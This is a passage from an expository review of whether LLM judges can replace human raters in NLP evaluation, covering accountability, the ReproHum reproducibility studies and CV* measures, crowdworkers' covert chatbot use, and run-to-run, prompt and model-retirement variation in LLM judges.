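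Chehbouni and colleagues call the enthusiasm for LLM judges premature, but they still see a role for them in longer and more realistic evaluations and in tasks that would expose people to traumatic material. Their follow-up, *LLJ Cards*, lists 45 questions for people who use LLM judges, such as how they validated their criteria, whether they tested the judge for reliability, and whether anyone should be measuring the quality being judged at all. Since this is advice on using judges well, their case for human raters holds only as long as researchers have not done this work.

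### Someone to answer for the judgement

If a team thinks experts have scored its system wrongly, it can ask for their reasons, and the experts can defend the scores or withdraw them. *ExecRubrics* (2026) describes LLM judges as black boxes whose scoring can be hard to inspect, reproduce or contest. An LLM judge gives reasons when asked, but Chehbouni and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed on such explanations had not tested whether the stated reasons produced the score.

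The argument combines two demands, that people can trace a score to the reasons for it and that a person takes responsibility for it. Tracing doesn't require human raters. *ExecRubrics* itself proposes turning the scoring criteria into program code so that anyone can read the rules and penalties, though it warns that badly written rules can encode bias or miss good answers. The person responsible doesn't have to be the rater either. Anonymous crowdworkers usually aren't accountable to anyone, and the researchers who publish a result can take responsibility for their LLM judge, as a chemist does for a set of scales.

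This reply is mostly right for research papers. But researchers can take responsibility only for an instrument they have tested, and most papers that use an LLM judge report no comparison with human raters. The reply is also weaker outside research, for instance when scores help decide whether a hospital adopts a system.

Having a person check the judge's scores is a compromise that can easily fail, because the person may approve a score without making an independent judgment. The University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes an experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people who saw a system's assessment before forming their own usually agreed with it, even when it was wrong.

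Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, therefore reverses the order. Experts first decide what a good answer must contain, and an LLM then looks for it. In Dietz's example, the systems have answered a question about the avocado trade:

1. An expert reads some of the answers, in random order and without the systems' names, and highlights a sentence about criminal groups in Mexico.
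2. The expert adds a note that avocados' popularity has led to more crime, and marks the point as essential, desirable or something to avoid.
3. The LLM rewrites the note as a question about how demand for avocados has contributed to crime. The expert can edit the wording.
4. The LLM shows which answers cover the point, with quotations, so that the expert can see whether the question is too narrow or too broad.
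5. The LLM grades every answer on every point, and a formula combines the grades into scores.

The LLM is not allowed to add points of its own. A team that disputes its score can see which point its answer missed and which passage or note the point came from. The method should also save work, because with 16 systems and 100 questions, experts would write 100 lists of points instead of rating 1,600 answers. However, Dietz describes a prototype and reports no experiment on whether it ranks systems more accurately. The LLM can still overlook a point that an answer makes, but people can find and correct that kind of mistake.

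### Ways of dividing the work

Dietz gives people the decisions about what matters and leaves the matching to the model. Chiang and Lee divide the work by stage instead, using LLM judges during development and human raters before release. In their ethics statement, they ask whether it is ethical to replace human evaluation, and answer that this is not their intent and that both methods are necessary. Dividing the work by stage leaves a gap, because many research systems never go into real use and the comparison that supports a paper's main claim falls between the two stages.

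Reiter's 2024 proposal sorts human evaluations by type. He thinks LLM judges can mostly replace crowdworkers and students, at least for rating common qualities such as readability, provided that no model judges its own output. Many such human evaluations are so badly designed or executed that he thinks LLM judges are definitely better. He would keep human ratings of subtler qualities, such as trust and safety, if the raters are experts or representative users. In one study he cites, experts rated the safety of GPT's replies to people struggling with their diets, and LLMs could not reliably reproduce the ratings.

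Reiter thinks LLMs can partly replace expert annotation, in which specialists mark the errors in a text. LLMs can attempt it once researchers understand the procedure and know what errors to expect, as in machine translation, but experts have to do the work first to get that understanding. Reiter doubted that LLMs could have found the errors that legal experts marked in one study of AI-written legal texts. That was a guess about the models of 2024, and better models could undermine this part of his view more easily than the rest. He thinks LLMs cannot, by definition, replace studies of real-world impact, because those studies measure what happens to users.

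Reiter has not reversed this position. In February 2025, he wrote in *NLG Evaluation 2025 vs 2015* (Reiter, 2025) that careful LLM judging often has some power to predict real-world usefulness and is much better than BLEU, but among human methods he still preferred error annotation by experts. In May 2026, he added that crowdworkers may secretly use LLMs to do the rating, which gave him a new reason to distrust them. A month later, in *Future of NLG evaluation* (Reiter, 2026), he called for more studies of impact, more qualitative analysis and more safety testing. He now writes less about who should rate texts and more about how little users can learn from any average rating.

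Researchers can also divide the work by language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) recommends that humans evaluate at least a small part of the data when a language has few digital resources, and that researchers use LLM judges only where no existing metric is as good. For medicine, *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) considers it important to check a judge against physicians before using it to compare medical models at scale.

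### What each camp would give to a model

The table simplifies the positions. Few people hold either of the first two in pure form, so those columns give what the arguments imply.

| Use of evaluation | Replace human raters | Keep human raters | Divide the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing versions during development | Model | Model | Model |
| Rating common qualities for a paper's main comparison | Model | People | Model, in place of crowdworkers (Reiter) |
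| Marking errors that need expertise | Model, after a check against experts | Experts | Experts first, then a model for familiar kinds of error |
| Validating other metrics | Model, after a check against people | People | People, with a model doing routine matching |
| Measuring effects on users | People | People | People |

The camps differ most over the middle three rows, and much of that disagreement is about facts:

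- Do human evaluations give the same result when another team repeats them? If they often don't, they are a weak standard for testing LLM judges.
- Does a result survive a change of judge, or only a second run of the same model?
- Does agreement with people on one set of texts carry over to new tasks and better systems?
- Do judges favor systems that resemble them or that learned from them?
- How many human ratings does it take to find out whether a judge is good enough? If the number is close to a full human evaluation, replacement saves little.

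## Can human evaluations be reproduced?

The reproducibility argument for LLM judges holds only if human evaluations often give different results when a second team repeats them. ReproHum, a project involving about 20 NLP labs, set out to test this by repeating published evaluations.

### The search for experiments to repeat

For *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) searched a leading NLP conference and a leading journal for papers from 2018 to 2022 that contained the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants". They found 177 papers and kept 116, after dropping those that only discussed human evaluation, needed specialists such as doctors, or had raters who would cost more than $2,000.

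Fewer than 5% of the 116 papers gave enough public information for another team to repeat the evaluation. In 59 papers it was unclear how many people had taken part, and in 37 what kind of people they were. The team therefore wrote to the authors. Only 39% replied, and many of those could not help, usually because they had since left a graduate student position and nobody had kept the files. The team eventually had full details for experiments from 15 papers, or 13% of the total.

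The other 87% of evaluations cannot be repeated under the same conditions, so nobody can find out whether their results would reproduce. The cause is mostly poor record-keeping, which would also prevent anyone from repeating an LLM judge's evaluation if nobody had saved the prompt. The sample leaves out evaluations by doctors and the most expensive evaluations, which were probably among the more careful.

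### Flaws in all six experiments

The team chose six experiments to repeat. The closer they looked, the more mistakes they found, until they gave up on exact repetition. They decided to standardise each experiment, correct it where necessary, and have two labs repeat the corrected version. Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024), in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, report at least one flaw in every experiment selected. They describe five kinds:

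- Errors in code. One program stored the factual errors that raters had marked, but kept only the last one in each sentence, so the totals came out wrong.
- Confusing forms. Raters had to score every sentence of a text by typing a list of numbers into one cell, separated by commas. Some entered two scores for a text with three sentences.
- Improper exclusion of raters or ratings. Some researchers dropped raters whose answers seemed too far from what they expected, without a recorded rule. In a paper outside the six, the rule for outliers was so strict that ratings of 2, 2, 1 and 0 would lose the 0, which made the raters seem to agree far better than they did.
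- Errors in reporting. One paper stated that it had used 50 inputs in each of two conditions, when it had used 25 in each.
- Ethical lapses. One team published the worker IDs of its Mechanical Turk raters, which are not anonymous.

Some of these flaws are more serious than others. In two of the six experiments, the only flaws were in reporting or ethics. One coding error, in a published script, would have shown raters the second system's texts twice and never shown them the third's. Its authors said they had introduced the error after the experiment, while documenting their code. So a flaw in every experiment does not mean that every conclusion was wrong.

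Six experiments are also a small sample, though Thomson and colleagues see no reason to think that researchers who did not share their files made fewer mistakes. They cite a review of trials submitted to an anaesthesia journal, which found flaws in 44% of the trials where data on individual patients was available and in 2% of those where it was not. Many experiments in any field may look sound only because nobody can check them.

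Switching to an LLM judge would prevent few of these mistakes. A program that loads the wrong texts or miscounts errors will do so whether the ratings come from people or a model, and researchers can misreport either kind of rating. Only the confusing form is specific to human raters.

### What papers report

The papers in ReproHum's search are now at least four years old. *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, published in June 2026, gives a more recent picture. Five annotators read 284 papers on long-form text generation from 2024 and 2025, and recorded which of 20 details about the human evaluation each paper reported. These are the rates for the main ones:

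| Detail | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Qualities that raters judged | 98% |
| Number of texts rated | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Instructions to raters | about 50% |
| Reasons for choosing these qualities | about 50% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| How the researchers recruited raters | 35% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Limitations of the human evaluation | 19% |
| Ethics review | 11% |
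| Statistical measures such as confidence | 9% |

The median paper reported 7 of the 20 details, although *Illusions of the Gold Standard* argues that most studies should report 15 or 16. None of the researchers had calculated in advance how many texts they needed to rate. The annotators gave credit for even vague information, so the real gaps are larger. The individual percentages are approximate because the annotators agreed only moderately with each other (0.51 on yes-or-no questions, corrected for chance), and their agreement was measured on just five papers.

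There are some signs of improvement. Of these papers, 23% did not give the number of raters, compared with about half in ReproHum's sample, though the two teams applied different standards to different kinds of paper. *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* (Thomson, Reiter and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 149 researchers in 2022 and 149 in 2024, and found that views and experience were shifting towards better practice.

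### Measuring the scatter between repeats

For the experiments that labs did manage to repeat, someone has to decide how close is close enough. Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, recommends against a simple verdict of "reproduced" or "not reproduced", and proposes several measures of degree instead. The one for single scores is CV*, a version of the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The formula is

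CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/4n) × s*/m

where n is the number of evaluations, m is the mean of their scores and s* is the standard deviation with a correction for small samples.

One case comes from the 2025 round of ReproNLP, a series of exercises in which labs repeat published evaluations. Yao and colleagues had built a system that writes questions and answers about children's stories. Five raters scored the readability of its output at 4.71 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. When the University of Twente repeated the evaluation with five new raters, the average was 3.85. The calculation goes as follows:

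1. The scale starts at 1, so subtract 1 from each score, which gives 3.71 and 2.85. Without this step, the same disagreement would look smaller on a scale from 1 to 5 than on a scale from 0 to 4.
2. The mean is 3.28 and the ordinary standard deviation is 0.608.
3. Standard deviations from very small samples tend to be too low. For two values the correction is to divide by 0.798, which gives 0.762.
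4. Divide by the mean to get 0.232, multiply by 1.125 (the other correction, for n = 2), and express the result as a percentage. CV* is 26.14.

With only two evaluations, CV* is almost equal to the difference between the scores divided by their mean, which here is 0.86/3.28, or 26.2%. Belz prefers three or more evaluations because an estimate from two is less reliable, but NLP teams rarely manage that many.

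In the overview of the 2025 round, Belz and colleagues describe a CV* of up to about 10 as good, 10 to about 30 as medium, and anything higher as poor. The readability scores therefore have medium reproducibility:

| | Original | Repeat | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference questions and answers | 4.95 | 4.38 | 15.51 |
| Yao and colleagues' system | 4.71 | 3.85 | 26.14 |
| Earlier system | 4.08 | 3.14 | 35.91 |

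Yet the order of the three is the same in both columns. The second group of raters was stricter with everything. If the paper's claim is that the new system writes more readable questions than the earlier one, the repeat confirms it. But readers can't reliably compare the 4.71 with a score from another paper.

Repeating an evaluation sometimes changes the order in which the systems rank. Belz gives the example of an evaluation involving news headlines, with three systems and two questions. On whether the texts were socially acceptable, the repeat had a CV* of 10.5 and preserved the order of two of the three pairs of systems. On overall quality, CV* was 44.8 and the order was exactly reversed. Since reproducibility differed between questions about the same systems, it makes little sense to call a whole study with several questions reproducible or irreproducible.

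In the 2025 round, five of the eight repeats ranked all the systems in the same order as the original, though one of the five compared only two systems.

### Which evaluations repeat well

From 2023 to 2025, labs in ReproNLP repeated 26 evaluations, counting each quality separately. CV* was below 10 for eight of them, between 10 and 30 for thirteen, and above 30 for five. These are some of the best and worst cases:

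| What raters judged | Raters in each evaluation | Type of answer | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of cross-language summaries | 7 | Best and worst of four | 1.1 |
| Clarity of texts | 60 | Score from 1 to 7 | 3.4 |
| Whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning | 120 (in the repeats) | Closer of two | 4.1 |
| Informativeness of meeting summaries | 4 | Score from 1 to 5 | 55.5 |
| Errors in scientific definitions | 2 | Yes or no | 58.7 |
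| Facts that contradict the data | 131 to 167 | Count | 84.8 |
| Redundant passages | 2 | Count | 149.7 |

The clearest pattern is that evaluations with more raters were more reproducible. Fourteen of the 26 evaluations had at least seven raters, and CV* was under 23 for all of these except the count of contradicted facts. Eleven evaluations had between two and six raters. CV* was above 25 for eight of these, and the other three all came from one study. We would expect this pattern, because a single severe rater can shift the average of a panel of two much more than that of a panel of a hundred.

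Belz and colleagues also found that evaluations with few response options tended to be more reproducible. In their table, seven of the nine evaluations with a CV* under 11 gave raters at most three options. However, the tendency is modest, because evaluations with at most three options were common overall and ten others had a CV* of 11 or more.

Relative judgements, in which raters compare texts with one another, had an average CV* of 16.4, compared with 23.1 for direct ratings of single texts. Their median was higher, however, at 20.5 compared with 18.2, so their lower average comes from avoiding the worst results. They may have avoided them because a strict rater and a lenient one can still agree on which of two texts is better, so the general drop in scores that occurred in the readability study cannot happen.

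The two worst results came from counting, but CV* exaggerates the problem. It divides by the mean, so it becomes large when raters are counting something rare. The raters who counted contradicted facts also counted supported facts, which are presumably much more common, and their CV* for those was only 11.9. For the same reason, CV* depends on which end of a scale is called zero. In the evaluation of scientific definitions, the original raters found errors in 16% of one system's definitions and the new raters in 57%, which gives a CV* of 112. If the researchers had reported the share of definitions without errors, the figures would have been 84% and 43%, and CV* would have been 64.

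None of these comparisons is a controlled experiment. Evaluations with many raters often use crowdsourcing platforms and ask simple questions, so the effect of panel size is hard to isolate. But other evidence also suggests that small panels are a problem. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real ratings to see how many it takes to tell a model that matches human raters from a slightly worse one. Their data included safety ratings from 123 people, who each rated the same 350 conversations. They simulated one model that answered like the people and another with 30% of its answers scrambled. The smallest sets of ratings that revealed the difference had 40 or 100 raters per conversation, depending on how the team calculated the result. For a collection of social media comments, one rater per comment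 was enough on half the measures. No single number is right for all purposes, but Pandita and colleagues conclude that researchers should seriously consider using more than the usual three to five raters per text.

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* found that, among NLP papers that give the number of raters, 32% used three and 20% used two. The typical human evaluation in NLP therefore has a small panel, like the evaluations that ReproNLP found hardest to reproduce.

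### LLMs as arbiters

Two repeats of the same human evaluation can produce contradictory results. In one study that Huidrom and Belz examined with LLM judges, human raters had scored meeting summaries for informativeness. Scores from the first repeat correlated with the original scores at 0.99, and scores from the second at 0.01. Summaries written by people scored 4.70 out of 5 in the original and 4.60 in the first repeat. In the second repeat they scored 2.40, lower than the summaries from two of the systems. The scores from all nine combinations of LLMs agreed with the original and the first repeat.

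Huidrom and Belz suspect an error in the repeat with the odd result, such as a bug that matched scores to the wrong texts. An unusual group of raters would probably still have agreed with the others to some extent, whereas scrambled scores would give a correlation of about zero. Their guess is plausible, and somebody could check it against the raw data. It also means that a poor reproducibility figure can come from an error in the repeat, since the ReproHum labs' own code can have bugs.

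For the 2025 round of ReproNLP, Belz and colleagues turned the method into a standard procedure and applied it to three studies. For each text, they used as many different LLMs as the original study had raters, gave them the original instructions with minimal changes, and combined the answers as the original study did. If they could not extract an answer from a model's reply, they substituted a random answer.

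The first was the evaluation of scientific definitions, by August and colleagues. Two people checked each definition for errors and could look things up online. The table shows the percentage of each system's definitions in which both raters found an error:

| System | Original | Repeat | LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 16 | 57 | 25 |
| GeDi | 33 | 51 | 35 |
| DExperts | 67 | 54 | 85 |

The LLMs ranked the systems in the same order as the original raters, and their scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the original scores and −0.16 with those from the repeat. Belz and colleagues conclude that the original is more likely to be close to the truth. The result is less clear for the percentage of definitions in which at least one rater found an error. The repeat gave 78% for all three systems, so it could not rank them. The LLMs gave 68%, 75% and 98%, again in the original order, but on average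 these percentages were closer to the repeat's than to the original's 38%, 52% and 86%. Since a definition either contains an error or doesn't, experts could check a sample to settle which system made the fewest errors and how common errors were.

Gu and colleagues compared two systems for summarising long documents, MemSum and NeuSum. Raters ranked the two summaries of each document, and a system's score is its average rank, where 1 is best. MemSum won in the original by 1.38 to 1.57 and in one repeat by 1.27 to 1.33, but lost the other repeat by 1.49 to 1.46. The LLMs preferred MemSum by 1.33 to 1.35. Belz and colleagues count this as agreement with the original and the repeat that MemSum won, which is formally correct. But with only two systems, a coin toss would agree with the majority of the human evaluations half the time, and a lead of 0.02 on about 30 summaries per system is too small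 to be conclusive.

The LLM scores did not clearly support either human evaluation in the third case, a study by Reif and colleagues of systems that rewrite sentences in a different style. Raters scored how well each new sentence kept the original meaning, using a slider from 0 to 100. The original raters put a paraphrasing system first of six, at 90.3, and the raters in the repeat put it last, at 45.8. The LLMs put it second, at 65.8. Their ranking matched the original raters' on 10 of the 15 pairs of systems and the repeat raters' on 9, but their scores were closer to those from the repeat. Belz and colleagues suggest that neither human evaluation may be accurate, and that more raters would be needed to find out.

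Disagreement with the LLMs does not by itself discredit a human evaluation. Huidrom and Belz say that, to help settle a dispute between human evaluations, several LLMs or combinations of LLMs of different types should each produce a separate evaluation. These should all agree strongly with one another and with one side of the dispute. The 2025 overview reports only one combined LLM evaluation per study, so readers cannot tell whether the models' evaluations agreed.

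The models may also have seen the original data. Reiter's *Do a sanity check on your experiments* describes how a model can score well on a test by finding the answers online and repeating them. The original studies, and many of the texts their raters read, were public years before the repeats. A model could not easily use the published scores, because the prompts do not mention which system wrote a text. But it might recognise human-written texts from a well-known dataset and rate them highly because they are familiar.

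The existing results cannot rule out that the LLMs had merely absorbed the original data. In all six studies, the LLMs' ranking of the systems was closer to the original ranking than to the one from the repeat that disagreed with it. None of the studies had two repeats that agreed with each other against the original. Such a case would be a much better test, because an LLM that had absorbed the original data would match the original, while one that was measuring quality should match the repeats. Until someone finds one, the arbitration is useful mainly for showing researchers where to look for mistakes.

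### Raters who use LLMs

Another threat to human evaluation, which has grown since most of the original studies, is that crowdworkers may use chatbots to do their rating. They earn more if they finish faster, and many now have a chatbot open while they work.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers through crowdsourcing. Forty-four of these 100 had noticed LLM use in their data. The share was 60% among those with more than five years of experience, which suggests that some of the less experienced researchers had missed it. The usual signs were a style typical of AI and suspiciously quick answers, though workers openly told nine researchers that they had used LLMs. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted to using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

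These figures show how many researchers have met the problem, but they are weak evidence of how many workers cause it. Velutharambath and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used LLMs to produce text, and a later study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, another crowdsourcing platform, said they used them to answer open-ended questions. All of this evidence is about writing, and there seems to be no comparable figure for ratings, which are what matters here. Workers may be less tempted to use LLMs for ratings, because choosing a number takes less effort than writing a paragraph. But asking a chatbot to rate a long text is still much quicker than reading it, and software agents that operate a web browser can fill in the whole form.

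Copying ratings from an LLM is also harder to catch than using one to write text, because a paragraph may have a recognisable style and a single score does not. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a detection method in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. The researcher has an LLM do the same task, then looks for agreement between workers that the LLM's answers do not explain. If the LLM gives 50 summaries a 4, for example, workers who have read them will still tend to agree about which of the 50 are better. A worker who copied the LLM's answers will show no such agreement with the others.

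Zhang and colleagues tested the method on real sets of labels with simulated cheaters added, and it was more robust than the alternatives. It works best against people who copy the LLM or click at random. People who read the text and adjust their answer to match the LLM's are much harder to detect. The researcher also needs an LLM whose answers resemble those of the model the workers use.

Undetected copying from chatbots would distort the debate about LLM judges. If two groups of crowdworkers consult the same chatbot, their ratings will agree, so the evaluation will look more reproducible and LLM judges will seem to agree better with people. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) provides some direct evidence. Crowdworkers who saw an LLM's suggestions moved towards its labels, and LLMs then scored better when the researchers tested them against the resulting labels. Those workers knew where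 the suggestions came from. When a worker secretly consults a chatbot, the researcher pays human rates for an LLM's judgment without knowing the model or the prompt.

This is a good argument against anonymous crowdwork, but it does not apply to raters whom the researchers know and can supervise. Technical obstacles such as blocking copy and paste help less. Velutharambath and colleagues note that these can reduce LLM use but do not eliminate it.

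### Replacement or better experiments

The evidence partly supports the premise that human evaluations are hard to reproduce. Scores often change by a quarter or more when the raters change. Rankings of systems are more stable, but three of the eight repeat evaluations in 2025 changed at least one ranking. That is too often when a paper's main claim may depend on a single comparison by three raters.

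Most of the remedies that follow from ReproHum's findings are ordinary. Thomson and colleagues recommend that a second researcher check the code, that raters choose scores from a menu instead of typing them, and that teams run a pilot and write down in advance their rules for excluding data. Reiter thinks that spending an hour or two looking through some of the data, outputs and results would catch many mistakes. ReproHum found one bug only because it seemed odd that two systems had identical scores. These precautions are just as necessary with an LLM judge, and perhaps more so, because there are no human raters to report problems such as duplicate texts.

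Better evaluations also need not cost much more. In ReproNLP's results, the number of raters means the number in the whole experiment, not the number who read each text. A team that can pay for 600 judgements could get them from three people who rate 200 texts each, or from 60 people who each compare ten pairs. The payments would be about the same, although recruiting 60 people would take longer. The second design has the features that were associated with good reproducibility, and its result would not depend on the personal standards of just three people.

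This works for qualities that ordinary readers can judge, but it is much harder to find 60 lawyers or doctors. Using 60 anonymous crowdworkers also brings back the risk that some will ask a chatbot. A team that can afford only two or three unsupervised raters has the weakest reason to prefer people to an LLM judge, since another two or three might well give a different answer.

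## Are LLM evaluations reproducible and transparent?

The reproducibility argument depends on a second team being able to run the same LLM judge and get the same result. This can fail if the model chooses words at random, the computer's arithmetic differs slightly, the prompt or scale changes, or the model is updated or withdrawn.

### Random sampling

An LLM computes a score for every possible next word and usually picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature zero the model always picks the word with the highest score.

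Chance can account for much of the variation in an LLM judge's scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models score answers to 29 questions 50 times, and attributes 44.7% of the variance in the scores to chance and the rest to differences between the questions' answers. If the errors are independent, averaging 20 scores would cut the variance due to chance to a twentieth, reducing its share of the total to about 4%.

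In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLMs score 977 practice essays for a Brazilian school exam, three times each at a temperature of 0.7. A judge's repeated scores for the same essay had a standard deviation of about 43 points on the exam's 0 to 1,000 scale. On a smaller set of essays, setting the temperature to zero removed between 38% and 100% of this variance, depending on the model.

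### Variation at temperature zero

At temperature zero, nothing about the choice of words is random, so the same prompt should always produce the same reply. In practice it often doesn't. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the problem to the way servers do arithmetic:

1. A provider's server handles requests from many users together, in batches of varying size.
2. The software has to add up long lists of numbers, and it groups the additions differently for different batch sizes.
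3. The computer rounds after each addition, so the grouping affects the total. Suppose it keeps three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and then 100.8 rounds to 101.
4. The scores of the possible next words therefore differ very slightly from run to run. If two words are almost tied, a different one can come out on top.
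5. Each word depends on the words before it, so the rest of the reply can take another course and end in another verdict.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes software that gives identical output for the same input regardless of how requests are batched, though it has some drawbacks. Researchers who use a hosted model usually can't choose that software.

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) measured how much the verdicts vary by repeatedly running a fixed version of GPT-4.1 at temperature zero. The judge compared two models' answers to 500 hard coding and mathematics questions from the Arena-Hard benchmark. Yorke turned the verdicts into a score from 0 to 100, where 50 means the models are equally good. Three runs on the same day gave 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. The first two differ by a CV* of about 2, comparable with the best human repeats in ReproNLP, although those repeats used new raters,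 which makes consistent results harder to get.

The individual verdicts were much less stable. Between any two runs, about 21% of the questions changed between win, tie and loss. Most of the changes cancelled out. Of the 105 questions that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. Close calls changed most often, with 43% of exact ties changing on a rerun, compared with only about 5% of strong preferences. The small differences in the total still affected rank on a crowded leaderboard, where one of the two models came 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 across runs.

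Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, reran four judges ten times each at temperature zero and found that the rate at which verdicts changed between runs varied widely by judge. Two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 differed on 0.13% of Arena-Hard comparisons, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 4.9%, and two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on up to 9.7%, depending on the benchmark. Yorke's rate was probably higher because the two models being compared were almost equal, so many comparisons were close. Ayyagari suspects the numerical causes described above but did not isolate them.

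Ayyagari's system-level results were steadier. No model switched from beating the fixed baseline to losing to it in any rerun, and with Gemini as the judge, the top three and top five models never changed. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least half of all pairs of reruns. But the limited number of questions caused more uncertainty than the judges did. Even a perfectly consistent judge would have left five to seven of the nine neighbouring pairs on the Arena-Hard leaderboard too close to separate.

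Run-to-run variation is usually a minor problem for a paper's main comparison, and a few reruns will show how large it is. It is more serious when researchers use individual verdicts, for example as training data or to flag unsafe replies.

### Changes of prompt, scale and model

A second team will often write its own prompt. Yorke tested how much this matters by changing the judge's instructions while keeping the questions and answers fixed:

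| Change to the instructions | Change in score | Questions with a different outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None (rerun) | up to 1.2 | 21.2% |
| Describe the task as coding assistance | +0.5 | 23.3% |
| Put accuracy before helpfulness | −0.5 | 26.9% |
| Ask for the verdict without reasoning | −4.1 | 41.6% |

Changing the task description had hardly more effect than rerunning the same prompt. Asking only for the verdict had a large effect, mainly because the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. It also made the judge more repeatable. Between reruns, 2% to 7% of outcomes changed when GPT-4.1 gave only a verdict, compared with 18% to 21% when it reasoned first, perhaps because a long reply has many more points where two words are almost equally likely and either could be chosen. This repeatability doesn't make the short prompt better, because a judge that defaults to a tie without comparing the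 answers closely will also be repeatable.

In the broadest comparison of such choices, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (October 2026) had ten recent models rate just over 500 sentences for sentiment and another 500 or so for toxicity. They combined each model with three prompts of different lengths and four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1, and 0 to 100), for a total of 120 designs. For comparison, 10 people had rated each sentence in the sentiment set, and 15 had rated each one in the toxicity set.

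The results are fairly reassuring. On scores converted to a 1-to-7 scale, a judge's average differed from the human average by a mean of only 0.11 points. Some single choices had much larger effects. Changing only the scale could move the average toxicity score by up to 0.93 points, mostly because judges overrated toxicity on the scale from −3 to 3. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the models interpreted its zero as "neutral" rather than the middle of the scale. With that scale excluded, the choice of scale made a difference of only 0.07 points on average.

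In a second task, the models were given the correct answers to 600 difficult exam questions and had to decide whether another model's answers matched them. They were right 96.5% of the time, and how much they reasoned made no difference. A detailed prompt made them stricter. With the shortest prompt, 81% of their errors came from accepting a wrong answer, compared with 52% with the longest prompt.

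The 96.5% is less impressive than it looks. For 553 of the 600 questions, Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated a verdict as correct if at least 90% of the judge designs gave it, so an error that nearly all the judges shared would count as correct. On the other 47 questions, which people resolved, two judges that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time. The two tasks, rating toxicity and sentiment, are also simpler than many in NLP research. Design choices mattered more for toxicity, on which people agreed less, than for sentiment, so we should expect them to matter at least as much for qualities such as coherence or likability.

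Switching to another judge model is a harder test of reproducibility. Ayyagari listed 15 expected results, for example that a company's larger model would beat its smaller one. Twelve held in all ten runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only eight held in every run of every judge. On MT-Bench, a benchmark with scores from 1 to 10, Gemini gave the ten models an average of 9.58 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them 7.64. The CV* between these averages is about 25, almost the same as when Twente's new raters scored the readability of questions about children's stories. Absolute scores from different LLM judges are therefore no easier to compare than scores from different human panels.

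### Updated and retired models

A team's LLM judge may change without the team noticing, because providers often point a general model name to their latest version. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same essays, and in every pair the two models differed in how strictly they scored. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5. A school that switched between them would see its pupils' scores drop sharply even if their writing had not changed. Having each version score 100 essays that humans had already scored, and correcting for the difference, removed the false decline.

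Retiring a model is worse, because researchers can't correct for a model they can't run. For example, *TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced a benchmark of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. It also introduced two automatic judges, one for truthfulness and one for informativeness, both fine-tuned from OpenAI's Curie model. By February 2024 OpenAI had taken Curie down, so nobody could use the judges any more. The Hugging Face user yizhongw and colleagues trained replacements from the open-weight Llama 2. The replacements can score new systems, but nobody can use the original judges to compare those systems with earlier ones.

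One of Chiang and Lee's judges, text-davinci-003, is also no longer available. According to *OMGEval* (2024), which had to replace the model as its baseline, OpenAI shut it down on 4 January 2024, about a year after Chiang and Lee submitted their paper.

NLP papers often use closed models that are later retired. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli et al., 2026) extracted the models used in 74,029 NLP papers published since 2018. Of the 20,575 papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 72% used at least one version since marked for retirement, and 34% used one that was no longer available. For 1,348 papers, every closed model they used from these providers was no longer available. These figures cover all uses of models, not only judging.

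Hosts can also retire models quickly. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested how consistently eight hosted models could describe the structure of a prompt, and the host withdrew four of them within ten weeks. Two of this section's other experiments lost access to a judge. Sonnet 4 became unavailable halfway through Sunkavalli's study, and Ayyagari had to drop a planned comparison with an older Gemini model.

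Human raters also become unavailable, but a human evaluation usually makes a claim about some group of readers, and a second team can test that claim on other members of the group. Researchers have no comparable group from which to replace a retired model such as Curie. A claim based on one model's scores is only about that model, unless the researchers have shown that other judges or people agree with it.

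### What storing a model fixes

A team that keeps its own copy of an open-weight model can keep using the same version after a host updates or retires it. Sarkar's models were open but ran on a company's servers, so a team that relies on a host can lose this advantage even when the weights are public.

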